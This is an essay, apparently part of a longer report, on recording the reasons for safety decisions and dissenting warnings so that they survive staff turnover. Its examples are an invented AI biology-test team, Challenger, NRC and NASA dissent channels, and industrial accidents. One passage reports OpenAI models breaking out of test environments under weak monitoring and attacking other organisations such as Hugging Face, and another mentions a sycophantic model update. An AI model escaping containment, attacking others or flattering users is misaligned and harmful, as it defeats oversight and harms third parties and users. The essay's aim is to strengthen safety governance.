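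Questions, options and criteria, or QOC, is a notation that Allan MacLean and his co-authors set out in 1991. The designer writes down a question about some feature of the thing she is designing, lists the options and states the criteria for judging them. She then marks whether each option does well or badly on each criterion, adds any arguments about those marks, and records the decision. For the alarm, the core of the result might look like this:

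| Criterion | Option: alarm at 60% | Option: alarm at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Catches a model that could match specialists in skilled hands | Does well | Does badly |
| Avoids needless two-week investigations | Does badly | Does well |

The table shows the trade-off clearly, whereas in IBIS the criteria may be buried in the arguments. If a later team finds a way to investigate alarms in a day, it can see that the case for 75% has become weaker. Designers usually draw up QOC afterwards to summarize their reasoning, which takes time away from other work. QOC also has no good place for questions that aren't about a feature of the design, such as why a model keeps failing on questions that contain tables. The answers may be among the most useful things a tester knows.

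The architecture decision record is much simpler. Software architect Michael Nygard proposed it in a 2011 blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. Each record covers one decision in a page or two, under five headings: title, context, decision, status and consequences. The last section lists bad consequences as well as good ones. Programmers number the records and store them with the code. When they reverse a decision, they keep the old record and mark it as superseded, so a newcomer can follow the changes.

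These records take less effort to write than the other two notations because the writer uses ordinary prose and doesn't have to classify every thought. But they capture less of the argument. Nygard's original headings don't include rejected alternatives, an owner or a review date, though a team can easily add them.

### What happened when people tried them

The best-known field trial took place at the computer company NCR, where a software team used a plain-text version of IBIS on a commercial project. Jeff Conklin and K. C. Burgess-Yakemovic reported on it in 1991. Reviewing the records exposed design errors, and the team estimated that catching them early saved more than the record-keeping cost. The team had no comparison project, so this estimate is weaker evidence than a measured saving. Dutoit and colleagues cite this work when they observe that successes often depend on special circumstances,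 such as a "champion" who pushes the method. Relying on a champion is a poor way to preserve knowledge when staff leave, because the champion may leave too.

In 1996 Laurent Karsenty tested whether such records help their readers. Engineers had to reuse an earlier mechanical design, and he gave them documents that described the solution and the reasons for it. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, report that the engineers found answers to 41% of their questions in the documents. These included questions about why the original designers had made a choice and what else they could have chosen. The other 59% included questions about how the parts connected and how the device did its job. The result means that readers need the reasons together with an ordinary description of how the device works, not that the reasons were poor.

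Sutcliffe and Ryan ran a trial with about twelve software designers from one company. They taught the group the QOC notation in roughly twenty minutes, then gave them fifteen minutes to design a device that would control a gas jet without causing an explosion. The notation took up 31% of what the group said, more than any other topic, while comparing possible designs took up 24%. At one point the designers argued over whether "handling power failure" was an option or a criterion.

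At the end, six designers rated QOC on a seven-point scale, giving it an average of 5 for ease of learning but only 3 for usefulness in their field. Eight months later, none of the designers had used it. Five of the seven who answered said they had not had the opportunity, and the other two said it didn't suit their work, which was mostly adding to existing software.

Fifteen minutes is a very short trial, and some of the talk about the notation must have been due to its novelty. Management had also done nothing to encourage its use. But none of the seven expected to use QOC again, and several thought it took too much time for what they got out of it. They weren't against methods in general, since nearly all of them used other design methods.

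The wider evidence is thin. *Design rationale* (2008), a review of the field, found that after more than thirty years of research, many and perhaps most projects had received little or no empirical evaluation. None of these trials tested whether a team that has lost its experts makes fewer mistakes when it has their reasons in writing, which is the most important question here.

### Why people don't write their reasons down

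Part of the explanation is that one person does the work and another benefits. Jonathan Grudin, who studied software for groups, argued that shared systems tend to fail when this happens. The biology tester would spend an afternoon writing a record for someone who arrives after she has gone. Her manager probably won't notice if she skips it, and by the time anyone needs the record, nobody will be able to ask her for it.

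Dutoit and colleagues give several other explanations for why designers may not record their reasons. Designers are short of time, and stopping to explain a choice can interrupt the intuitive part of skilled work. They may not want their bosses or the public to know their real reasons, or they may fear lawsuits. A written argument also gives opponents something to attack. At an AI company, for example, a tester may hesitate to write that her team relaxed a threshold because a launch was close, even though her successors would need to know.

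When people do write, they often record the wrong things. Parnas and Clements blamed this partly on what they called myopia. By the end of a project, the writers have lived with the major decisions for so long that they take them for granted. They document the small details they are afraid of forgetting, and a newcomer can't make sense of the result.

Researchers have proposed many remedies, most of which are meant to make it easier to record the reasons for a decision. For example, a team could start from a standard set of questions and arguments for its field and write down only where its own case differs. This might suit alarm thresholds, since the same questions come up for every test, but it wouldn't help with a kind of danger that nobody has tested for.

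Teams could also drop the notation and attach informal notes to the thing they are designing, or save their existing emails and chats and organise them later. This takes the writer almost no effort, but the reader may have to search through thousands of messages to find one reason. It also fails when people settle a matter in an unrecorded conversation.

Thomas Gruber and Daniel Russell suggested storing engineering data in place of explanations. They had evidence that designers can often reconstruct the reasons for an old design from such data. A safety team should keep its raw results, including those from failed versions of a test. A successor who found the scores of 62% and 77% might well guess why the team gave up on 75%, but she would be less likely to guess that a manager had insisted on a number or that the team had taken something for granted.

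It would be better to give the writer her own reason to write. Parnas and Clements did this by using their documents to do the design work, and they didn't count a decision as made until it was in a document. Improving the writer's own thinking doesn't seem to be enough of a reason, because Dutoit and colleagues report that designers also resisted methods with that aim. A firm rule might be enough. For example, the company could refuse to put a threshold into use until the team has filed a one-page record, so the tester would need the record to get her own work approved. *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (Chua and Ajila, 2026) also recommends mandatory decision records, and credit in performance reviews for writing them.

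A rule like this can produce empty paperwork, so it should apply only to decisions that could cause harm if a successor reversed them without understanding them. Dutoit and colleagues think that safety-critical systems are among the few areas where recording reasons is likely to be worth the effort, because failures there are so expensive. They mention that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, explicitly requires its decisions to be traceable.

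### Letting a language model draft the record

Language models have made drafting much faster, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for not recording decisions. Chua and Ajila suggest that a model could write decision records from discussions of proposed code changes. They also think it could partly reconstruct lost reasons from a program's structure, tests and change history.

They also worry about errors. A model can produce a false explanation that is confident and plausible, and once it is in the files, later readers will treat it as fact. Given the biology team's code and chat log, for example, a model might write that the testers chose 60% to reduce false alarms. This is backwards, because an alarm set at 60% goes off more often than one set at 75%. The tester would spot the mistake in seconds, but six months after she has left, there may be nobody who can.

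Chua and Ajila report that, in a computer simulation, a project that adopted all eight of their measures raised a company's "knowledge capital" by 63.8% compared with a project that adopted none. This is not evidence that AI-drafted records work, because the result is simulated and covers all eight measures together. The knowledge capital score gives 40% of the weight to staff expertise, 35% to code and documents and 25% to outside relationships, weights they describe as illustrative.

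It therefore makes sense to use a model before people leave, while the person who made the decision can correct the draft. Chua and Ajila call for human review and for labels on everything a model has written. A company could also require the model to link each stated reason to the message or test result that supports it and to mark any other reason as a guess. If the people involved have already left, a reconstruction may still be useful, but readers should treat it as a hypothesis.

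Chua and Ajila warn that developers who delegate their thinking to AI may understand their own systems less well. If Naur was right that the understanding matters more than the text, a team that never writes its own reasons could end up with excellent records that nobody can use.

### A complete decision record

The biology tester in the invented team has a few weeks left in her job. Her record below uses Nygard's format and adds the alternatives, the assumptions, a sign that would show the main assumption has failed, an owner and a review date.

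| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Biology test: raise the alarm at 60% |
| Status | In force. The team made the decision in March 2026. The lead biology tester wrote this record on 7 December 2026 from memory and from saved results, and another biology tester checked it. |
| Decision | If a model answers at least 60% of our 200 questions correctly in the routine test, the company delays its release while specialists examine it for two weeks. |
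| Context | Five human specialists averaged 75% on the same questions. The routine test uses simple prompts and understates what a model can do for a skilled user. |
| Alternative: 75% | We tried this first. One model scored 62%, so the alarm stayed off. After two weeks of expert prompting the same model scored 77%, which is better than the specialists. |
| Alternative: 50% | This would have delayed an older model that scored 52% and reached only 66% with expert prompting. |
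| Alternative: no fixed number | We would have had to argue about every result with a launch date approaching. |
| Reason for 60% | Expert prompting added about 15 points, so a model at 60% in the routine test may reach the specialists' 75% in skilled hands. |
| Weak points | The 15 points come from two models. They make no allowance for a user who makes many attempts, which is the subject of a separate warning. |
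| Main assumption | The test's questions and answers are absent from the model's training data. If they are present, a high score may reflect memory and not ability. |
| Signs that it has failed | The model scores at least 12 points higher on our 200 questions than on 100 new ones of equal difficulty that we have kept offline. Or it can complete the random string of characters that we put in every test file. |
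| What to do then | Don't rely on the score, whether high or low. Delay the release, write new questions and repeat the test. Don't raise the threshold to compensate. |
| Consequences | We expect some false alarms, each costing two weeks. |
| Owner | The lead biology tester until 29 January 2027, then the manager of the research group that the other two biology testers are joining |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or before the next model's release if that is earlier |

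A successor who reads this can infer that expert prompting would probably raise the latest model's score from 54% to about 69%, slightly below the specialists' score. She also knows that this estimate is based on only two earlier models, so she might decide to run two weeks of expert prompting on the latest model too.

The assumption about training data needs a sign of failure because otherwise nobody would notice when it stopped being true. Someone might post the questions on a public website, and the company might then collect that page with millions of others to train its next model. The leak would raise the score and cause a false alarm. After a few false alarms, staff might start to dismiss them or raise the threshold to 75%, and then miss a dangerous model.

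The tester chose 12 points because a smaller gap could easily be luck. With 200 old questions, 100 new ones and a score near 60%, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the model's favour only about once in forty tests. Checking for the random string takes less work. A model that can complete the string has almost certainly seen the files, but this check can miss a model that saw a copy of the questions without the string.

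The owner is whoever holds a particular post, so the duty doesn't lapse if the research group's manager also leaves. The owner still has to know about the duty and accept it, and a line in a table can't ensure that.

### What EU law requires, and who may read it

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these records compulsory. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required companies that offer new general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation up to date. Under Annex XI, this documentation must describe the design of the model and its training process, with "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes the model as posing a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models.

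For models in that category, the annex also requires a detailed description of how the company evaluates them, including its criteria, metrics and results. The 60% threshold would presumably belong in that description. But the annex mentions rationale and assumptions in its passage on the model and its training, so a company could arguably report the threshold without explaining it. The biology tester's record includes more than the annex clearly requires.

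The company must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities when they ask for it, but doesn't have to publish it. The AI Office and national authorities must protect the company's trade secrets. Businesses that build products on the model receive different documents under Annex XII, which doesn't require the reasons behind design choices. The public is entitled only to a summary of the content the company used for training.

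A regulator with power over the company may ask for the file, which gives the company a motive to write it that a future colleague can't provide. The prospect of that request may also encourage lawyers to remove the doubts and awkward reasons that a successor would most need. Annex XI doesn't require the company to show the file to its own staff, so the compliance department could hold a complete set of reasons that the new owner of the biology test has never seen.

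## Recording a warning so that it outlasts the person who gave it

A decision record explains what a team chose, but people also need somewhere to record objections their managers did not accept. Objections are easier to lose than decisions because nothing in the finished product reflects them, and the person who remembers them best may be about to leave. A warning record is a dated entry containing a safety concern, the evidence for it, the action its author wants, who must respond, and their response.

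The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is probably the best-documented case of a warning that failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died.

### Boisjoly's warnings before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, with a primary ring and a backup secondary ring in each joint. Roger Boisjoly worked on the seals at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA. After a flight in January 1985, he found that hot gas had blown past the primary rings in two joints. The rings had been at 53°F (12°C), colder than on any earlier flight, and he thought the cold had caused the leak. As Boisjoly recalled in *Pre-Disaster Background*, he presented his findings to three successively higher review boards, and NASA managers insisted that he soften them for the later ones.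 The final chart still linked low temperature to the leak, but its conclusion was "Condition is acceptable".

Thiokol's laboratory tests in March supported him. The testers squeezed a ring between two plates, then pulled the plates apart somewhat more slowly than a joint opens in flight. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. Thiokol's engineering managers thought the results were too sensitive to release, and NASA didn't see them until July.

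By then Boisjoly was also worried about an April flight, on which the primary ring in a joint near the nozzle had burned through in three places and the secondary had begun to erode. On 31 July he wrote to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a full-time team with the authority to fix the problem.

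His memo was blunt, and he sent it to a senior person, but he asked only for a team. He didn't ask anyone to stop flying in the meantime, and he didn't mention cold. His boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to investigators the following February. Thiokol did set up the team he asked for, but it struggled to get staff and equipment. Boisjoly complained about this in an activity report on 4 October, which he gave to his boss's secretary. He never received a comment or learned whether anyone had passed it on.

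The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, later reconstructed the night before the launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. In a conference call that evening, Lund presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was "appalled", but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, disputed Thiokol's interpretation of the data. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F.

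The Thiokol staff left the call for about half an hour to confer. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they realised they weren't getting through. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. Lund testified that the Thiokol staff had slipped into trying to prove the motor would fail, when normally they had to prove it was ready.

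Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, so Thiokol's Joe Kilminster signed a page of reasons for launching and faxed it. Nobody sent NASA a written record that engineers still objected.

At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, to discuss bad weather where ships would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings, which Mulloy considered a resolved matter for his own level of management. At five in the morning they told William Lucas, the director of their NASA centre, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then settled it. Lucas testified that he didn't pass this on because he had seen Kilminster's signed fax. Aldrich, two other senior officials and the launch director testified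 that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known.

### Misconduct or mistake?

The commission blamed the managers and the system they worked in. It found that NASA's booster managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". In July 1985 NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. Nothing in the system required his superiors to consider those waivers. If the commission was right, the main remedy is to make sure warnings reach the people who decide.

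The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar view and abandoned it. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, concluded that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she described discovering that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that followed an extra review, so Mulloy had obeyed the rules. Engineers and managers had accepted the O-ring damage together, and each safe flight became a precedent for accepting a little more. She called this the normalization of deviance. Reviews began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but by the time they reached the top they had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the doubts.

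Vaughan also argued that Boisjoly's memo sounded weaker inside NASA than it does now. "Catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts, so insiders had stopped hearing it as an alarm. The point is useful for warnings in general but less convincing for this memo, because Thiokol had restricted it and few people at NASA can have read it before the accident. Boisjoly also used personal rather than bureaucratic language when he wrote of his "very real fear" of losing a flight.

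Boisjoly told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objected that the word "mistake" hides who was responsible. He thought the managers should have told their superiors about the dispute whether or not the rules required it. He has a point about blame, but Vaughan's account is more worrying for anyone designing a procedure because, if it is right, replacing the managers with more honest people would not have fixed the problem.

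Vaughan also noticed that of the fifteen working engineers on the call, the commission took testimony from only the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. The two accounts are consistent if the other eight said nothing, in which case NASA had no way of knowing what they thought.

### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

A dissent channel is a formal procedure that lets staff contest a decision and requires a reasoned written reply. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two. The first, non-concurrence, applies to drafts. For example, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* reports that ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina before the NRC issued it. A reviewer who disagrees with such a draft can refuse to concur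 and explain why.

The other channel is the differing professional opinion, which staff and contractors can use to challenge a position that the agency has already adopted. Under the directive issued by the NRC (2023), it works like this:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement with her supervisor.
2. If that doesn't settle it, she submits a standard form.
3. The managers of the programme assign the case to a senior official, usually the head of an office or region.
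4. After consulting her, the official appoints a panel of employees who know the subject.
5. The panel reports its conclusions and recommendations.
6. The official sends her a decision with reasons and sets dates for any follow-up work. The target is 135 business days, or about six months.
7. She can appeal, normally to the agency's executive director for operations, who has a target of 77 business days.
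8. The agency files the complete record.

If the follow-up work falls behind, the official must tell her why and give a new date. A surrogate can also receive the decision for her. AI companies could use surrogates for people who resign, so that somebody inside the company is still entitled to an answer.

In 2008 someone used the procedure to object to the NRC's plan for closing a long-running safety issue about debris that could block a reactor's emergency cooling. On 4 November, Leeds (2008), in *Ad Hoc Review Panel*, named three colleagues to examine the objection. The list of papers that the NRC (2010) released shows the case was on appeal by the following July. Anyone can still find out who judged the objection and when it was appealed. Taking eight months to reach an appeal may be tolerable for a question that had been open for years, but it is too slow for an AI model due for release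 in two weeks. The 2023 directive added a rapid procedure, and officials can act at once on a filing that suggests an immediate danger.

Few people use these channels. The NRC has a few thousand staff but had at most 25 non-concurrences a year from 2007 to 2019, judging by the scale of its chart. Fear of retaliation may be one reason. The NRC (2002) review that proposed the appeal step also recommended measures to reduce that fear, and the agency was still studying reprisals in 2018. Legal protection can help, but it doesn't stop a manager from quietly preferring someone else for promotion.

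The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared dissent channels across US agencies in *Stifling Dissent*. It found few public cases where a channel changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration. That is discouraging, although outsiders would rarely hear about a supervisor who corrected a draft to avoid a formal objection.

Written dissent can also be useful to people the author never had in mind. In September 2026, when the NRC was rewriting its regulations and had just completed a reorganisation, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to the agency to request non-concurrences, among many other documents. The committee would have had difficulty requesting objections that staff had only made aloud.

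### NASA's formal dissent

NASA, which lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, now has its own procedure, called formal dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, which uses the older name, requires the dissenter to have a sound rationale, to think the matter important enough for higher managers to review, and to specifically ask NASA to record and resolve the dissent. Someone who only believes that another option is better doesn't meet these conditions.

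According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the procedure helps even when the two sides can't agree, because the next manager up gets a clearer presentation of the dispute. The dispute then rises one level at a time, if necessary to the head of NASA, with guidance from officials called technical authorities. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) lists three kinds, for engineering, safety and health, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that their funding doesn't come from the project in dispute. With such a system in 1986, an engineer would have had a way to bypass Mulloy and Reinartz.

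NASA's training slides mention many cases in which dissent led to improvements. This is weak evidence, since slides meant to encourage dissent would naturally focus on its successes. I also doubt that the procedure would have helped Boisjoly much, because the dissenter has to request it. He believed that managers had the right to overrule him and felt that he had done all he could. Late at night, just after his own bosses had changed sides in front of their customer, he might well have filed nothing. The person chairing such a meeting should ask each engineer for a view and write down the answers. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* does tell project managers to actively seek out dissent.

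These channels also work poorly when the dispute is with the people at the top. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the agency's interim head a letter of formal dissent against changes dictated by the White House, according to Flying magazine. The administration dismissed their objections. Safety staff at an AI company would have the same difficulty if they objected to a release date set by the chief executive.

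### Two warnings at OpenAI

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests (the article also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

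The Times saw the emails, so the employees almost certainly gave the warning. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from the employees. The claim that better monitoring would have stopped the attack is a reasonable inference. The headline isn't quite right, because the executives did reply. They gave a reason for hurrying, but apparently didn't say whether the monitoring was adequate.

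OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Pusateri added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article. The response leaves open whether the two employees had used those channels and whether anyone there had to give them a reasoned answer.

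Fear doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. A week after OpenAI fired them from safety jobs, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the company's oversight bodies. They complained that their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak, but said that staff could disagree openly until then. Describing the earlier culture as open does strengthen their complaint. Still, if they are right, OpenAI's employees could raise a concern freely before the firings but had no way to make anyone deal with it.

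The testers who doubted the April 2025 GPT-4o update had a different problem, because they had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. Boisjoly was in much the same position when he couldn't quantify his concern. In both cases the other side's numbers didn't show whether the concern was justified. Users' approval is a poor check on whether a model flatters them, since many people enjoy flattery.

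A tester with a hunch can still make it harder to dismiss by saving half a dozen conversations that bothered her, describing what they have in common and asking for a specific test before the launch. A request for a sycophancy test would have given OpenAI's managers something definite to accept or refuse.

### What to put in a warning record

These cases suggest six things that a warning record needs:

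- The claim, including what has changed since the company last accepted the risk. Otherwise readers may take it for one more item in a familiar category.
- The evidence, including whatever counts against the claim. The author shouldn't have to prove that a disaster will happen.
- The action she wants, both now and while the company is looking for a permanent solution. Boisjoly got his team, and the shuttle kept flying.
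- A named decider with the power to stop the activity. Aldrich could have stopped the launch, but nobody told him.
- A written reply with reasons, by a fixed date. An executive may answer that the schedule matters more, but should have to sign that answer.
- The event that reopens the matter. For the O-rings, it could have been any forecast that put the rings below 53°F.

The author's own words should also stay attached to every summary, so that nobody can soften them on the way up.

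In its decision record of 7 December 2026, the invented team assumes that none of the biology test's 200 questions are in the models' training data. A week later, a colleague finds 40 of them, with answers, on a public website. Whoever copied them left out the random string that the team puts in its files, so searching for the string won't reveal the leak.

The latest model scored about 54% on those 40 questions and on the other 160. Suppose that the next model is no better but has memorised the 40. It will get all 40 right and about 86 of the others, which makes 126 out of 200, or 63%. That is enough to set off the alarm at 60%. But it would be only about 9 points above the result on the 100 unseen questions, and the team's existing check looks for a gap of at least 12, so the check would probably miss the leak. The tester therefore files this record:

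| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Biology test: 40 questions may be in the next model's training data |
| Raised | 14 December 2026, by the lead biology tester |
| Claim | The next model may score too high because it has memorised answers. Staff may then learn to dismiss the alarm, and miss a dangerous model later. |
| What has changed | Our decision record of 7 December assumes that the questions are absent from the training data. |
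| Evidence | A public website has carried 40 questions and answers since October. The company collected pages from that site in November. |
| Doubts | The company's filters may have removed the page. We have not searched the data. |
| Action wanted | Before training starts on 18 January 2027, find and remove the 40 questions, including reworded copies. Until then, don't use the routine score alone to clear or delay any model trained on this data. |
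| Who must decide | The head of model training, who can postpone the start. Reply due by 21 December 2026. |
| Reply | 18 December, head of model training: "Partly accepted. We will remove exact copies. Searching for reworded copies would delay training by three weeks, and the testers have 100 unseen questions as a check." |
| Author's response | The unseen questions can't reliably detect a leak this small. We will also report the score on the 40 questions separately. |
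| Reopen if | The next model does at least 17 points better on the 40 questions than on the other 160, someone finds another copy, or anyone proposes raising the 60% threshold. |
| Who watches for this | The lead biology tester until 29 January 2027, then the manager of the research group that the other two biology testers are joining |

Chance alone would produce a 17-point gap in that direction only about once in forty tests. The head of training refused part of the request, but gave a reason a successor can check. If a search for reworded copies later takes a day instead of three weeks, the reason no longer holds.

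The tester should also write a record of the warning she emailed earlier about users who make many attempts. The manager promised to look at the warning, but nobody was assigned to notice when that promise came due.

### False alarms and hindsight

Most warnings will turn out to be wrong, and answering them takes time away from other safety work. Suppose staff file 120 warnings a year, 6 of them are right, and each reply takes 2 hours. The company then spends 240 hours a year on replies, or 40 hours per correct warning, which costs $6,000 at an assumed $150 an hour.

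Replying to a correct warning prevents harm only if it changes what the company does. If the duty to reply changes the decision in only one of the six cases, the company has spent all 240 hours, or $36,000, to avoid one harm. That is worthwhile if it stops a model from breaking into another company's computers, but not if it only prevents a clumsy answer about train times, so the duty to reply should cover only warnings about serious harm.

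If five authors a year appeal, and three people spend 40 hours each on every appeal, appeals add 600 hours a year and raise the time spent per correct warning from 40 to 140 hours. I think this is still worthwhile for dangers on the scale that frontier developers test for, but a company couldn't spare the time for an NRC-style panel on all 120 warnings.

Acting on every warning would be far worse. If each one delayed a release by two weeks, a year's warnings would add up to 240 weeks of delay. Whoever decides must therefore be free to reject a warning, and some of those rejections will look terrible afterwards.

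Hindsight makes NASA's handling of the O-rings look worse than it was. The O-rings didn't stand out then as they do now. Vaughan found that the Rogers Commission was shocked to see the words "acceptable risk" on the boosters' risk charts, but it had examined only those charts, and the same words appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster that sank cost a lot of money. NASA also didn't simply ignore its engineers, since the same people who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay.

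Companies should therefore also keep the warnings that proved wrong. Without them, nobody can tell whether 6 or 60 out of 120 warnings were right, and an investigator can't see what else the decision-maker was worried about at the time. The count will never be exact, because when a company acts on a warning and nothing happens, it may not learn whether the danger was real.

A decider who expects 19 out of 20 warnings to be wrong may also start sending everyone the same reply. Someone outside her department could check ten randomly chosen replies a year to see whether each one addresses the warning's claim. If she had answered only that the tests must move quickly, the reply would fail this check.

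## Reviewing a reorganisation for safety before it happens

Both of the biology tester's records name the manager of a research group as the person who takes over on 29 January 2027. The handover will work only if the manager still has that job, has accepted the duties and has the power to carry them out. The company can check this before it moves anyone. Three official inquiries into fatal accidents describe what can happen without such checks, though the evidence that staffing caused the accident is much stronger in some cases than in others.

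### Flixborough's missing engineer

In early 1974 the works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, left Nypro's chemical plant at Flixborough, in eastern England. Nypro was still looking for a replacement when the plant exploded on 1 June, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. The company was also in the middle of a reorganisation, which it planned to finish on 1 July.

The plant heated cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, under pressure in a row of six reactors. In late March staff found a crack about six feet long in the fifth. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove it, connect the fourth reactor to the sixth with a pipe, and restart the plant. According to the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the public inquiry, the managers saw the bypass as "a routine plumbing job". Only one person at the meeting was seriously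 worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked.

The openings were 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The pipe needed two bends because the reactors stood at different heights, and it had flexible bellows at each end. The pressure inside pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, and nobody calculated whether the assembly could withstand it. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The engineers hadn't read the manufacturer's guide to the bellows, which clearly warned against an arrangement like this one. They finished the pipe the day after the meeting, and it held for two months.

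Nypro knew its engineering department was weak. It had asked an engineer with mainly electrical qualifications to coordinate the department, and had told staff they could call J. F. Hughes, a senior engineer at another company, if they had problems. This arrangement relied on staff recognising when they had a problem, and nobody asked Hughes about the bypass. The managing director and the general works manager, both chemical engineers, didn't recognise it as a mechanical engineering problem. Nypro had listed the post as vacant, but apparently hadn't realised that it had also lost the person who could tell when a repair needed a proper design.

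The inquiry concluded that a qualified works engineer with enough authority would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors before restarting. The inspection would have taken several days, and the inquiry believed, but was not certain, that someone would then have noticed at least some of the problems with the pipe. The causal link to the vacancy is fairly strong because the fatal mistake was in the missing engineer's own field. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, is less cautious and attributes the unqualified design to the vacancy.

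The inquiry rejected some experts' theory that a different pipe, 8 inches wide, was to blame, because the theory required a long series of unlikely events. The National Archives still mentions a fire at that pipe as a possible cause of the bypass failure. If those experts were right, the vacancy would matter less.

The inquiry recommended that, while a post is vacant, special care be taken with any decision that would normally involve its holder. In this case, senior managers should have consulted Hughes about both the cracked reactor and the bypass.

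### Longford's engineers move to Melbourne

In 1992 Esso moved the engineers at its gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia, to Melbourne (Clarke, 2000, *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*). They could still give advice from there. Between 1993 and 1997 Esso also changed the jobs of the operators and maintenance staff, and operators took on troubleshooting. Each 12-hour shift had one supervisor.

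On 25 September 1998 the Longford plant's supply of warm oil failed. Hearman's *Longford royal commission* (1999) reported that a heat exchanger became so cold that its metal turned brittle and broke. The explosion that followed killed two employees and seriously injured eight. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that it affected gas supplies to 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, and many people had no gas for 19 days.

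The royal commission that investigated the accident mainly blamed poor training. Employees, supervisors and senior managers hadn't known enough about the dangers that followed a pump shutdown. An engineer at the plant might have recognised the danger, but the commission was cautious about the effect of the move.

The World Socialist Web Site (1999) quotes the commission, which counted the engineers' transfer as part of a reduction in supervision. The commission also noted that Esso had failed to carry out a HAZOP, a systematic search for ways a plant can go wrong. It wrote that if these failings resulted from a desire to control costs, Esso's policies "may have been a contributing factor". The website, which has a strong political viewpoint, said this played down the cuts, noting that Esso had reduced its workforce by 16% between 1992 and 1998 and halved the number of maintenance jobs.

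The causal link is weaker at Esso's plant than at Flixborough, because the plant ran for six years after the engineers left and nobody can show that one of them would have been there when needed. It is clearer that Esso failed to consider whether their departure would affect safety, because it didn't apply its change-review procedure when it reorganised its own staff.

### Nimrod XV230 and the 900 initiatives

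On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe, according to *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013). Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, had led the official review of the loss. In his 2009 report, the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* covers eight years of almost continuous reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence.

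In 2000 the ministry merged the logistics organisations of the army, navy and air force, which supplied and maintained their equipment. General Sir Sam Cowan, who ran the new organisation, set a target of cutting its costs by 20% by 2005. He told the review that he could equally have chosen 15% or 25%, and admitted that he hadn't assessed the risks of the programme as a whole. He thought an overall assessment was unnecessary because staff would assess each measure as it came up. By mid-2002 there were more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives. Haddon-Cave rejected Cowan's argument because separate assessments would miss the combined pressure on the people who had to carry out the changes while keeping the aircraft safe.

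The RAF lost several safeguards in the process. In 2000 it abolished the post of chief engineer, which also ended the regular reviews that the chief engineer had chaired for each type of aircraft. At these reviews, the officers in charge had to justify the aircraft's safety and answer the chief engineer's questions.

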